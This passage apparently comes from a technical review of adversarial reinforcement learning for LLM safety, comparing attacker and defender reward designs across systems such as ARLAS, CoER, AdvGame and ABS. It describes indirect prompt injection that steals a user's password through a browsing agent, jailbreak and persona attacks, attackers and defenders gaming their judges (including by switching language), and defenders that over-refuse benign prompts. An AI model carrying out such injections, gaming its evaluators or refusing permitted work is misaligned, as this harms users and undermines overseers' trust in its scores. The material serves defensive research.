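| Largest gap between best and worst answer | 60.1 |
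| Highest average reward | 58.5 |
| No preference | 57.5 |
| Lowest average reward | 56.7 |
| Highest variance in reward | 54.8 |
| Smallest gap between best and worst answer | 52.3 |

Favouring prompts with the lowest average reward is the closest equivalent of an inverted reward, and it did slightly worse than having no preference. But most of eva's gain came from another round of training on rewritten prompts. Having no preference added 5.9 points, and the regret estimate added only 2.6 more. With 500 test requests, that difference could partly be chance. The poor result for variance is also puzzling, since prompts with a large gap usually have a high variance. On another test, AlpacaEval 2, eva's regret version raised the win rate by almost 4 points, but by only 0.3 points when the scoring controlled for answer length.

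Training instead on new prompts written mainly by people gave 59.8% on Arena-Hard, so eva's main advantage may be that it needs no new human prompts. But eva needs a reliable reward model. Ye and colleagues keep theirs fixed and acknowledge that the creator can drift towards prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. On such prompts, a large gap may reflect a scoring error rather than a weakness in the solver.

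More recent methods for choosing prompts often estimate difficulty without mentioning regret. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) predicts how often the model will succeed on each prompt, because prompts it has mastered or finds far too hard teach it little. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes several similar methods that don't require the model to attempt every prompt first. *Actor-Curator* (2026) adapts its choice of problems to maximize the model's overall performance. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that regret in environment design serves the same purpose as scores for how learnable a task is. These methods choose useful exercises for a model and don't simulate an attacker.

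*Robust Critics* (2026) applies regret to attacks in multi-turn conversations, but as part of the defender's training objective. The defender compares the rewards under several guesses about the other party's intent and measures how far each reward exceeds the lowest. This regret doesn't determine which attacks the defender faces.

### Why regret doesn't give the attacker a goal

Regret removes the attacker's incentive to create situations in which nobody could do well, but it still measures success only by what the defender loses, so it treats all avoidable losses alike. In the bank example, the attacker would earn nothing for a fire that no precaution could have prevented, but it would earn as much for a preventable fire as for a theft of the same value.

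For a chatbot, rewarding the attacker with regret may rank attacks the same way as inverting the defender's reward. The rankings are identical whenever a perfect answer is always available and always worth the same. In the earlier example, the defender scored 1 for deflecting and −1 otherwise. It averaged −0.8 against attack A, which mostly drew nonsense, and 0.4 against attack B, which sometimes drew harmful compliance. It could have deflected both, so the best attainable reward is 1 for each attack. The regret is therefore 1.8 for attack A and 0.6 for attack B, which is the inverted reward plus 1 in both cases.

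An estimate like eva's could rank the two attacks differently, but only by accident. With four answers per prompt, the average gap between the best and worst answer is about 0.7 for attack A and 1.5 for attack B, because attack A draws nonsense so consistently that all four answers are often equally bad. The estimate ranks attack B, the harmful one, higher at first. If training reduced attack A's nonsense rate from 90% to 50%, its average gap would rise to 1.75 and it would rank higher again. To make the attacker consistently choose the harmful attack, the designer has to include harmful compliance in its reward.

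## When the attacker has a task of its own

Some attackers want one particular thing, such as a password, so their goal is easy to write down. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a flight. The assistant is the defender. It has the user's password and can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. A stranger has planted instructions on one of the pages to send the password out. The US standards agency NIST calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. The threat already affects products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find such attacks on a browser agent.

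The table shows the four ways the episode can end. The assistant gains a point for completing the booking and another for keeping the data private, and loses a point for each failure. The last column gives invented values for a data thief. The thief does best when it steals the data and the booking still goes through, because a user who has a ticket has little reason to investigate or change the password.

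| Outcome | Assistant | Attacker, if inverted | Attacker who wants the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, nothing leaked | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Task not done, nothing leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task done, data leaked | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task not done, data leaked | −2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The thief most wants a theft that nobody notices, but the inverted reward is the same for that outcome as for a ruined booking with no leak. The reward is highest for a theft that also ruins the booking, which draws attention to the theft.

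This trains the attacker to sabotage the booking. An attack that only tries to ruin the booking, and succeeds with probability p, earns the inverted attacker −2 + 2p on average. An attack that only tries to steal the password, and succeeds with probability q, earns −2 + 2q. Sabotage therefore earns more whenever it is more likely to succeed. It probably is, since an assistant can fail at a booking in many ways but leaks the password only by taking a particular kind of action.

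Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If privacy counted three times as much as the task, sabotage would still earn more than theft if it succeeded more than three times as often. If the designer dropped the task from the assistant's reward, an attacker given the negative of that reward would aim only at the data, but the assistant could get a perfect score by never opening a web page. The assistant's reward has to include both the task and privacy, while the attacker's has to include only the leak, so one can't be the negative of the other.

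### Systems that reward sabotage

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the assistant's column of the table as the defender's reward. A judge gives the defender +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for meeting the legitimate part of the request. The defender attempts each task several times, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's average reward. The second term is meant to stop the defender from rejecting everything, but negating it also rewards the attacker for making the defender fail at the legitimate part of the request.

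AgentSafeEvo's attacker writes the whole task, including the tools and what they return, so it could also write tasks that nobody can complete. To give such tasks less influence, the system multiplies both players' updates from each task by a weight

w = 1 + λ × (σ − σ̄) / max |σ − σ̄|

where σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on that task, σ̄ is the average of σ over the tasks written from the same seed, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Tasks with mixed results then count for more. But sabotage that works half the time gives the same σ as theft that works half the time, so the weight doesn't direct the attacker towards theft. AgentSafeEvo reports better resistance to attacks with no loss of general ability. None of its four baselines rewards an attacker for harm alone, so they don't show whether such an attacker would have trained a better defender.

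Sabotage can also be the right goal for an attacker. In *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the author of a web page who wants the assistant to fail. To reward this attacker, *AdvSim2Real* saves a run in which the assistant succeeded, replays it up to a chosen step, inserts the attacker's instruction and lets the assistant continue. The attacker gets credit only if the run now fails, so it gets none for mistakes the assistant would have made anyway, much as regret excludes mazes that nobody can solve.

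Training raised the assistant's completion rate on 150 form-filling tasks from 48.1% to 57.5% against the attackers it had trained with, and from 23.0% to 30.7% against Kimi-K3, a large model that took no part in training. Hashmi and colleagues didn't measure whether attackers achieved anything beyond making the assistant fail, so these figures don't show how the assistant would handle an attacker trying to steal something. They also didn't check that each task was still possible after the attack. Their simulated web pages sometimes lose a button that the task needs, so some of the remaining failures may be unavoidable.

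### Rewarding only the leak

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, come closer to the thief's goal. Their method, ARLAS, trains an attacker and an assistant as separate models in a simulated browser with invented user data. An episode lasts at most five steps. At each step the attacker adds text to the page and the assistant acts, and a program checks whether any of the private data appears in the assistant's output. The rewards come at the end:

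| How the episode ends | Attacker | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | +1 | −1 |
| Task succeeds | −1 | +1 |
| Task fails or time runs out | −1 | −1 |

The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but the rewards sum to zero only in the first two rows. In the third row both players lose, so the attacker gets +1 for a leak and −1 for any other ending. It therefore gains nothing directly by ruining the task. The attacker might still learn to slow the assistant down, because each extra step gives it another chance to get the data, but a real thief would do that too.

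A leak lowers the assistant's reward exactly as much as a failed task does, so once the assistant can't finish the task, it has no incentive to protect the data. ARLAS also ends the episode at the first leak, so training never includes a case where the data leaks and the assistant still finishes the task. The attacker therefore can't learn to get the data without disrupting the task.

Before the joint training, Wang and colleagues trained both models to imitate successful episodes by larger models, because untrained models rarely succeeded in either role. They also dropped tasks that a larger model almost never solved, after finding that some pages lacked the necessary information.

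### Training against earlier attackers

An assistant that trains against only the newest attacker may forget how to resist earlier attacks, and the two can then cycle through the same attacks and defenses, as in the disguise game. ARLAS prevents this by drawing the assistant's opponent for each training episode at random from all the versions of the attacker saved so far. The attacker trains only against the newest assistant, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of ones that training has already fixed.

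The table shows how differently trained versions of one model, Gemma 3 12B, did against ARLAS's final attacker on new tasks.

| Assistant's training | Data leaked (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 15 |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 48 | 26 |
| Attacks from an automated search | 39 | 34 |
| ARLAS, newest attacker only | 41 | 33 |
| ARLAS, all earlier attackers | 34 | 35 |

The population reduced leaks by seven points without lowering task completion. But the assistant still leaked data in a third of episodes, and the attacker improved faster than the assistant did. When Wang and colleagues paired the two at the same stage of training, the leak rate rose from 22% before reinforcement learning to over a third at the end.

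The other results are weaker. On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks and attacks that ARLAS didn't train on, the attack success rate fell only from 6.3% to 5.4%. With a second model, Qwen3 14B, the trained assistant leaked more often against the final attacker than the original did (17% compared with 12%). That model was already hard to attack, so it had little room to improve. All these comparisons change the assistant's training partners but keep the attacker's reward the same, so ARLAS doesn't show what an attacker with an inverted reward would have achieved.

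### Leaks in tasks that succeed

If an episode ends when the attack succeeds, it can't show how often the attacker gets its data and the user still gets the task done. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) lets the episode continue and scores the two results separately in seven areas of tool use, including shopping, travel and banking. It calls its game general-sum because, after a failed attack, the defender's reward depends on whether the user's task succeeded, while the attacker's doesn't.

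| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task done | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attack fails, task not done | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds, task done or not | 1 | −1 |

The attacker earns the 0.05 for producing attempts in a valid format. Unlike in ARLAS, the defender loses five times as much when an attack succeeds as when it gives up safely, so it has a reason to protect the data even when it cannot complete the task.

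The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 61.1% of the tasks under attack but only 39.6% safely. In the other 21.5%, it completed the user's task but the attack also succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 41.3% of cases overall, so the user's task was still completed in about half of the successful attacks. With the inverted reward in the first table, the attacker would have gained no more from these attacks than from spoiling the task. CoER's attacker receives the full reward for them, though it gets nothing extra for leaving the task intact.

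Joint training reduced the attack success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%. The defender then learned to imitate two stronger models, using 5,760 recordings of them completing tasks safely, mostly under attack. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% and raised safe completion to 76.2%. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, but joint training made it more effective. With the same teachers and amount of data, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against an untrained defender that imitated recordings made under fixed attacks. Using recordings made under the jointly trained attackers reduced this to 6.0%, and also starting with the jointly trained defender reduced it to about 0.3%.

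The final defender also held up when Zhang and colleagues froze it and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.6%. When four saved attackers each made two attempts, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. All these attackers started from the same base model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed.

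CoER keeps earlier versions of both players, so its attacker also trains against old defenders. Without the saved versions, the attack success rate after joint training was 28.1% instead of 25.8%, a smaller effect than the population had in ARLAS.

### A success test for each episode

Stealing data is only one of many things an attacker might want. A goal-conditioned attacker receives a goal at the start of each episode, and its reward depends on a test written for that goal. Training then looks for the attacker A that maximises

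the average over goals g of R_g( M( A(g) ) )

where A(g) is the attack written for goal g, M is the defender, and R_g tests whether the defender's answer achieves the goal.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* how to produce such tests in large numbers. They asked a language model for goals, each paired with a criterion. One harmless goal was to make an assistant persuade its user to exercise every day, and its criterion was whether the answer urges daily exercise. They put the criterion to a judge model as a yes-or-no question about each answer, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the attacker's reward for success. They multiplied this by scores for variety and brevity, so an attack that clearly failed its goal received almost no reward, however original it was.

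Each planted instruction needs its own test because no general judge can recognise when an attack has succeeded. A recommendation to exercise, for example, is a good answer to a health question but a sign of an attack in a summary of the user's emails. A designer who wants to invert the defender's reward to get the attacker's therefore first needs a judge that understands what each user asked for.

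Beutel and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed GPT-4 Turbo, with about 4,700 goals for training and 1,100 others for testing. Training raised the share of test goals the attackers achieved from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on how the researchers rewarded variety.

Their second experiment, on jailbreaks, suggests that an attacker rarely achieves its goal when its reward isn't tied to that goal. Attackers trained only on a general classifier for harmful text succeeded 96% of the time by the classifier's standard, but 0% of the time by the tests for their assigned goals. Rewarding the average of the two scores raised success on the goals to only 15% with one version of the method and 3% with the versions that made repeated attempts, because the attackers mostly optimized for the classifier's score. An average gives half the reward for a harmful answer that has nothing to do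 with the goal. Multiplying the scores would give no reward for such an answer, but the attacker would then have little to learn from until it began to achieve its goals. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an option but don't report trying it for this pair of scores.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one attacker can handle goals it never trained on. A large model turns a plain description of each goal into a list of success criteria. The attacker earns 1 for meeting the criteria, 0 for a failed attack and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack. Training raised the best attacker, a version of Qwen3-8B, from a 34% success rate to 85% on the kinds of goals used in training. On new kinds of goals, its success rate rose only from 21% to 29%, though another version reached 38%. Separate detection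 programs measured success on the new goals, so the improvement there isn't just skill at pleasing the judge used in training.

On some of the new goals, every attack failed. The system had changed these goals so much when preparing the attacker's instructions that the attacker was aiming at something different from what the detector was testing for. A designer who writes a separate reward for every episode therefore has to check the goals as well as the attacks.

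Both of these projects train only the attacker, but *GPT-Red* gives the attacker specific goals and trains the defenders too. According to the data company Appen's analysis of *GPT-Red*, each training environment specifies what the attacker can change, such as part of a web page or an email, and what counts as a failure. The attacker earns reward for causing that failure, and the defenders earn reward for resisting it and completing the original task. The Hacker News (2026) lists failures such as fraudulent payments, stolen cloud credentials and disabled two-factor authentication. It also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained against GPT-Red, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injections. That comparison reflects every change between the two models, so it doesn't measure the effect of the attacker's reward alone.

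Goal-conditioned training also lets the designer decide how much practice the defender gets against each type of attacker, whereas an inverted reward leaves this to the attacker. The designer can make sabotage one goal among many and set its share of the episodes according to how common or harmful it is.

### Earlier evidence from competitive games

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied the same question earlier in simulated sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, they trained attackers against opponents whose policies were already trained and frozen. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, by taking positions that made the runner stumble. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the attack largely stopped working. Zero-sum rewards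 suited these games because a blocker gains only from the runner's failure.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, dropped the zero-sum assumption. Their attacker maximises

its own expected reward − the victim's expected reward

In a zero-sum game, this is twice the attacker's own reward, so nothing changes. In other games, the attacker has to consider both its own gain and the victim's loss. Guo and colleagues reported that their attackers exploited victims significantly better than attackers trained by the earlier method, and that victims retrained against them became harder to exploit.

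This objective suits a rival who benefits from the victim's losses. For the data thief in the first table, it restores part of the incentive for sabotage. An unsuccessful attack scores 0 − 2 = −2, a ruined booking scores 0 − 0 = 0, and an unnoticed theft scores 1 − 0 = 1. Sabotage improves on an unsuccessful attack by two points and theft by three, so sabotage still has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than one and a half times as often as theft. Besides dropping the zero-sum assumption, the designer therefore has to decide whether the attacker's reward should depend on the victim's losses at all.

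### Setting the values target by target

Planners use security games to schedule patrols and inspections. For each target, the planner specifies separate payoffs for the defender and the attacker, both for when the attacked target is guarded and for when it isn't. In these Stackelberg games, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on such a game in 2007 to randomise its checkpoints.

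As an invented example, suppose a company can have a person review either the files its assistant deletes or the messages it sends, but not both at once. An attack that meets a review is worth 0 to both sides. Otherwise the values are:

| Target | Company, if not reviewed | Data thief, if not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | −6 | 1 |
| Sending private data | −4 | 4 |

Let c be the probability that the person reviews messages. If the company assumes the attacker gains whatever the company loses, it expects the attacker to gain 6c from deleting files and 4(1 − c) from sending data. The company's best plan makes these equal, so c is 0.4 and it expects to lose 2.4 either way. But the real thief gains only 0.4 from deleting files and 2.4 from sending data, so it always sends data. 60% of the company's reviews go to checking for deletions, which this thief never attempts.

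With the thief's actual values, deleting files is worth c and sending data is worth 4(1 − c), so the thief values them equally at c = 0.8. If the company reviews messages 79% of the time, just below that point, the thief still slightly prefers to send the data, and the company's average loss falls from 2.4 to 0.84. This result depends on the company being right about what the attacker wants. Against a vandal who wants to delete files, the company loses 4.74 on average with the same plan, about twice as much as with the plan based on inverted values.

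## What is lost when the rewards no longer cancel

When the rewards no longer cancel, the minimax guarantee no longer applies. A defender trained against an attacker with one specific goal may then do badly against an attacker with a different goal, as the company that planned its reviews around a data thief's goals did against a vandal. The designer also has to keep the training stable and make sure that neither model can exploit the judge.

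### The step in the proof that needs inversion

The proof of Theorem 1 by Liu and colleagues, that a defender at equilibrium gives no unsafe answers, needs an inverted reward at one step. Write V(a, d) for the defender's average reward when the attacker plays a and the defender plays d, (a*, d*) for the equilibrium pair, and a⁰ for an attacker that sends nothing but one prompt that draws an unsafe answer. The step is

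V(a*, d*) ≤ V(a⁰, d*) = −1

With an inverted reward, this holds because the attacker's best response minimises V. If the attacker maximises a different reward U, its best response implies only that

U(a*, d*) ≥ U(a⁰, d*)

This puts no limit on V, so the proof fails.

A narrower guarantee survives if the attacker's reward matches the harm that the designer most wants to prevent. Suppose the attacker earns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 for anything else, and the defender always earns more by refusing a harmful request than by complying. A defender at equilibrium then never complies with one:

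1. Suppose the defender sometimes complies with a harmful prompt p, with probability q.
2. An attacker that sent nothing but p would average q. The equilibrium attacker plays a best response, so it averages at least q too.
3. The defender must therefore comply with some of the harmful prompts that this attacker actually sends.
4. The defender would earn more by refusing those prompts, so its strategy was not a best response, and the pair was not an equilibrium.

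This argument holds even if the two rewards don't cancel. It also avoids Wen and colleagues' objection that Theorem 1 guarantees safety only on average, because the attacker can gain from even an occasional harmful answer. But it assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. If a faithfulness check restricts the attacker to prompts that are faithful to one of its seeds, the guarantee covers only those prompts.

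The guarantee doesn't cover failures that hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker. At this equilibrium every prompt earns the attacker 0, so its reward doesn't favor any prompt over another. The defender can keep answering some prompts with nonsense and lose no reward, as long as the attacker never sends them. In the earlier example, the defender scored 1 for a deflection and −1 for nonsense or harmful compliance. If the defender can learn to deflect every harmful request, an inverted reward guarantees it a score of 1 against any attacker at equilibrium. With an attacker that earns reward only for compliance, the guaranteed score falls to −1, the lowest possible.

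In theory, a KL penalty on the attacker closes this gap. The penalised attacker keeps some probability on every prompt its starting model could write, so the defender must answer all of them well to play a best response. In practice, a training run contains too few prompts for this to help much. AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' system with separate rewards, trains for at most 1,000 steps on batches of 32 seeds. With two prompts per seed, the attacker writes at most 64,000 prompts, so the defender is unlikely to see one that the attacker sends once in a million attempts.

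The defender's own KL penalty weakens the guarantee slightly. At the optimum that Paulus and colleagues derive, the odds of one answer over another are

odds under the starting model × (odds that the judge prefers it)^(1/β)

With AdvGame's β of 0.1, the exponent is 10. Suppose the starting model deflects a request half the time and complies the other half. If the judge prefers the deflection 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the trained model complies about once in 3.5 billion answers. If the judge prefers it only 60% of the time, the trained model still complies with 1.7% of such requests. So when the judge's preference is weak, even perfect training leaves a small rate of harmful answers.

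### AdvGame's claim of a unique equilibrium

General-sum games can have several equilibria with different rewards, but Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one. For any given prompt, the KL penalty makes the defender's optimization problem strongly concave, so it has a single peak and only one distribution over answers is best. That distribution doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt, so they can find it without knowing the attacker's policy. They then hold this ideal defender fixed and apply the same reasoning to the attacker, which gives one best distribution over prompts for each seed.

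If this worked, AdvGame's designer wouldn't have to worry about which equilibrium training reaches, just as in a zero-sum game. But the ideal defender in the first step knows the seed and whether it is harmful, while the real one sees only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

When the defender cannot see the seed behind a prompt, its best response depends on the attacker's policy, so the defender's and attacker's problems can no longer be solved one after the other. Suppose the attacker can rewrite both a harmful seed and a benign one into the same borderline prompt. The defender earns 1 for deflecting when the seed is harmful or complying when it is benign, and −1 otherwise. If 70% of these prompts come from harmful seeds, deflecting earns an average of 0.4 and complying earns −0.4. If the attacker lowers that share to 30%, complying becomes the better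 choice. A defender that knew the seed would earn 1 every time, whatever the attacker did.

A perfect faithfulness check would remove this particular ambiguity. If one prompt were faithful to both seeds under AdvGame's rules, an answer to the benign seed would also answer the harmful one, so the benign seed would not be benign. But AdvGame's check is a language model that can make mistakes, and the attacker has an incentive to produce borderline prompts. Even with a perfect check, a vague prompt could come from several benign seeds that call for different answers.

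The argument also treats the probability of each answer to each prompt as a separate number that training can adjust freely. In a neural network, the same weights determine all these probabilities, so the training problem can have many local optima. A designer therefore can't rely on AdvGame having only one equilibrium, or on training to find it, though none of this proves that there are several.

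### Keeping the training stable

Two models that train together can each change too much in response to the other. If the attacker finds a new attack that works, the defender may change sharply to stop it and lose some of what it had learned. Paulus and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping a slowly changing average of each model's weights. The averaged attacker writes the prompts, the averaged defender answers them, and the newest versions learn from the results. When the run ends, the researchers keep the averaged models.

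The paper's formula and its value for γ don't quite match. The formula gives the newest model a weight of γ in each update of the average, and γ is set to 0.95, so taken literally, the average would be almost identical to the newest model. But the paper also calls 0.95 the decay rate, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its previous value and takes 5% from the newest model. On that reading, the last 14 steps contribute about half of the average. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code before choosing a value.

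The idea of averaging comes from Nash-MD, an algorithm that repeatedly trains a model against a mixture of its latest version and its starting version. In a simplified setting, the latest version provably converges to an equilibrium, whereas many older results apply only to the average strategy over a run. The proof requires the two players to be symmetric, so it doesn't carry over to AdvGame, where the attacker and defender have different tasks and each trains against the current guess at the other's equilibrium strategy. The experimental evidence for averaging is better, since removing it increased successful attacks more than freezing the attacker or scoring answers one at a time did.

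Averaging also requires a learning method that can use outputs from a slightly different model, such as direct preference optimisation, AdvGame's main method. Paulus and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On Qwen, its rewards fluctuated more and ended lower than those of direct preference optimisation. On Llama, the GRPO-trained defender stopped almost all disguised attacks but refused more than half of the benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues say better settings or rewards might improve these results.

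*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from a team at Microsoft, improves GRPO in this kind of training by splitting the reward into several scores, or channels. On a harmful request, the attacker's first channel measures how far the defender's answer achieves the attacker's objective. The second scores the attacker's prompt for coherence and for keeping to its objective and strategy. Attackers that reason before writing have a third channel, which penalises rambling and refusing to take part. The defender has one channel for harmful requests and one for benign ones.

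The system normalises each channel before adding them together. For each score in a group of attempts at the same objective, it calculates

z = (score − group average) / standard deviation

and then adds the z values with weights that the designer chooses. For example, suppose one attack scores 0.1 for success and 0.5 for the quality of its prompt, while another scores 0 and 0.9. Adding the raw scores gives 0.6 and 0.9, so training would favour the attack that achieved nothing. After normalisation, each attack is one standard deviation above average on one channel and one below on the other. The weights now decide which matters more. Without this step, early training could teach the attacker to write tidy prompts and ignore whether they work.

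Normalisation can also magnify noise when all the attempts in a group score about the same. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia address this in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, which describes a system for testing financial chatbots. They add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, and they discard groups whose standard deviation is below 0.001. If a group's standard deviation is 0.01, the added 0.1 makes a score 0.01 above average count as 0.09 instead of 1.

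The Microsoft team also trains the attacker first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start. The attacker practises with single prompts and then with conversations in which it can react to each reply. The two models then train jointly, with one frozen while the other learns. The attacker works only on harmful requests, and benign requests reach the defender unchanged. The defender therefore practises being helpful, but unlike in AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, no attacker searches for harmless prompts that it wrongly refuses.

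*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports attacks that transfer well to models not used in training, and defenders that are competitive on safety and lose little general ability. But the attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent techniques for keeping them varied didn't help. The team warns that the defender may therefore be weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Training against a learning defender evidently doesn't guarantee variety, although it did help in Self-RedTeam.

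Neither project shows that separate rewards caused the instability. AdvGame used separate rewards with two learning methods, and was stable with one and unstable with the other. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker's and defender's main scores on harmful requests are exact opposites, yet the attacks still lost variety. In theory, learners in a general-sum game may cycle without settling, but in these experiments the learning method seems to have mattered more than whether the rewards cancelled.

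### Attack rewards that count false successes

Liu, Kemik and colleagues show that an attacker's reward can count attacks that didn't work. Their attacker tries to get past a guardrail, a set of filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In each of 50 training rounds, it writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rates the chatbot's compliance with its policy from 0 to 1, and the attacker earns 1 minus that rating. When the researchers checked early results by hand, they found that the rewards could overstate the number of successful attacks.

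Some of the false successes came from attacks that left out the data they were supposed to hide. In one task, the attacker has to hide a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, from a program that detects it. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks successful. Changing a digit has a similar effect, because the detector's response no longer shows whether it would have caught the original number.

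The system gives credit for evasion only if the attack contains the prescribed value. A strict text match can reject valid attacks, such as one containing a name written in unusual characters that a person could still read, so the researchers compared several models for recognising disguised values. Their tests include attacks containing plausible personal data other than the prescribed value, because the checker must not accept just any phone number.

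Other false successes came from a judge that credited the wrong failure. For example, an attack meant to make the chatbot give unauthorised financial advice might make it reveal a customer's address instead. This is a real failure, but not the attacker's goal. The attackers that Beutel and colleagues trained only on a general harm classifier had a more extreme version of this problem. To avoid it, the bank's scorer receives the specific policy and the criterion for breaking it, and rejects successes that it attributes to an unrelated failure.

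This rule still depends on the judge attributing the failure correctly. In a set of cases the researchers reviewed themselves, the large model Opus 4.8 had credited breaks of the intended policy that never happened. Training Laya, a much smaller model with 421 million parameters, on Opus's labels greatly increased its agreement with Opus, but this can also teach it Opus's mistakes. The researchers don't yet recommend replacing the judge in training, because their comparisons used recorded conversations and didn't test how a different judge would change what the attacker learns.

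Technical faults can create false successes too. If the chatbot crashes and returns an empty answer, a poorly designed scorer may count this as a guardrail failure. The bank's system gives the attacker no credit for an empty answer or an unreadable score. It also removes the episode from training, because otherwise the attacker would learn to avoid whatever prompt it happened to send when the system crashed.

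The Microsoft team added similar rules. Its attackers sometimes answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the defender. The system now sets the prompt score to zero if the prompt contains signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists. The defender could also evade the judge by changing language, so it gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin. Such rules work only for tricks the designer already knows about.

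The bank trains only an attacker, but the same errors would affect a defender trained alongside it. If the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, a false success rewards the attacker and penalises the defender for what may have been a good answer. If separate tests determine the two rewards, an error in the attacker's test wastes training on a bad attack but doesn't directly teach the defender to give a worse answer. The designer must then check two tests instead of one. If the same underlying model judges both, as in AdvGame, the two rewards may also have related errors.

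Training with one judge and testing with another is a useful check. When Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam's 7B model with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, eight of eleven safety measures improved further. This suggests Self-RedTeam's gains don't depend on exploiting WildGuard, though the two judges could still make some of the same mistakes.

### One model or two

Some criticism of zero-sum training concerns the separate choice of having one model play both roles. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that self-play weakens the attacker and that even its equilibria may be useless. Only the weakening of the attacker comes from sharing a model.

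The argument about equilibria uses the simplified score from Theorem 1, in which a refusal always earns 0. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can earn more than 0. Refusing everything is then a best response for the defender, and the attacker can't lower the defender's reward any further, so the two are in equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium with an ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones helpfully. Both defenders satisfy Theorem 1, although the one that refuses everything isn't useful.

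This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it doesn't apply to the full Self-RedTeam reward. As calculated earlier, when every reward value is 1, a defender at equilibrium never over-refuses if the model can learn to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Using separate models for the attacker and defender would not fix the simplified game, because its always-refuse equilibrium depends only on the rewards.

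The argument about a weaker attacker does depend on sharing. When one model plays both roles, La Malfa and colleagues write its update as the average of

r × [ ∇ log π(answer | prompt) − ∇ log π(prompt) ]

where r is the defender's reward and each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make that output more likely. If the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the answer more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, the signs reverse. Both changes act on the same weights, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that they interfere until the model settles for attacks that it can already handle. They call this self-consistency.

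Part of this behaviour is normal, because a separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the exact negative of the defender's, so no update can improve both, although they also say that one can. A more plausible worry is that training the model to answer safely also makes it worse at writing attacks. How much this happens has to be tested, because the two roles have different instructions and a large network may be able to keep them separate.

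Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) freezes the original model and adds two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter learns to attack and the other to defend, so the two roles no longer share trained weights. The reward is the same as in Self-RedTeam and remains zero-sum. For the 14B model, the larger version of ABS adds about 250 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total, and trains in five hours on three GPUs.

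The table shows attack success rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Persona prompts tell the model to act as a character without rules.

| Model and test | Before | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, disguised requests | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| 3B, persona prompts | 67.7 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
| 7B, disguised requests | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| 7B, persona prompts | 61.3 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| 14B, disguised requests | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
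| 14B, persona prompts | 64.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 |

ABS has a clear advantage over Self-RedTeam only for the smallest model. Of seven measures of refusing harmful requests, ABS does better on all of them at 3B, the two are about even at 7B, and Self-RedTeam does better on five at 14B. Larger models may have more capacity to keep the two roles apart. The adapters could also explain the pattern, because ABS changes far fewer weights than full training does, which may protect a small model's abilities. The 3B model's average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with ABS. Testing a version with one adapter shared by both roles would separate the two explanations.

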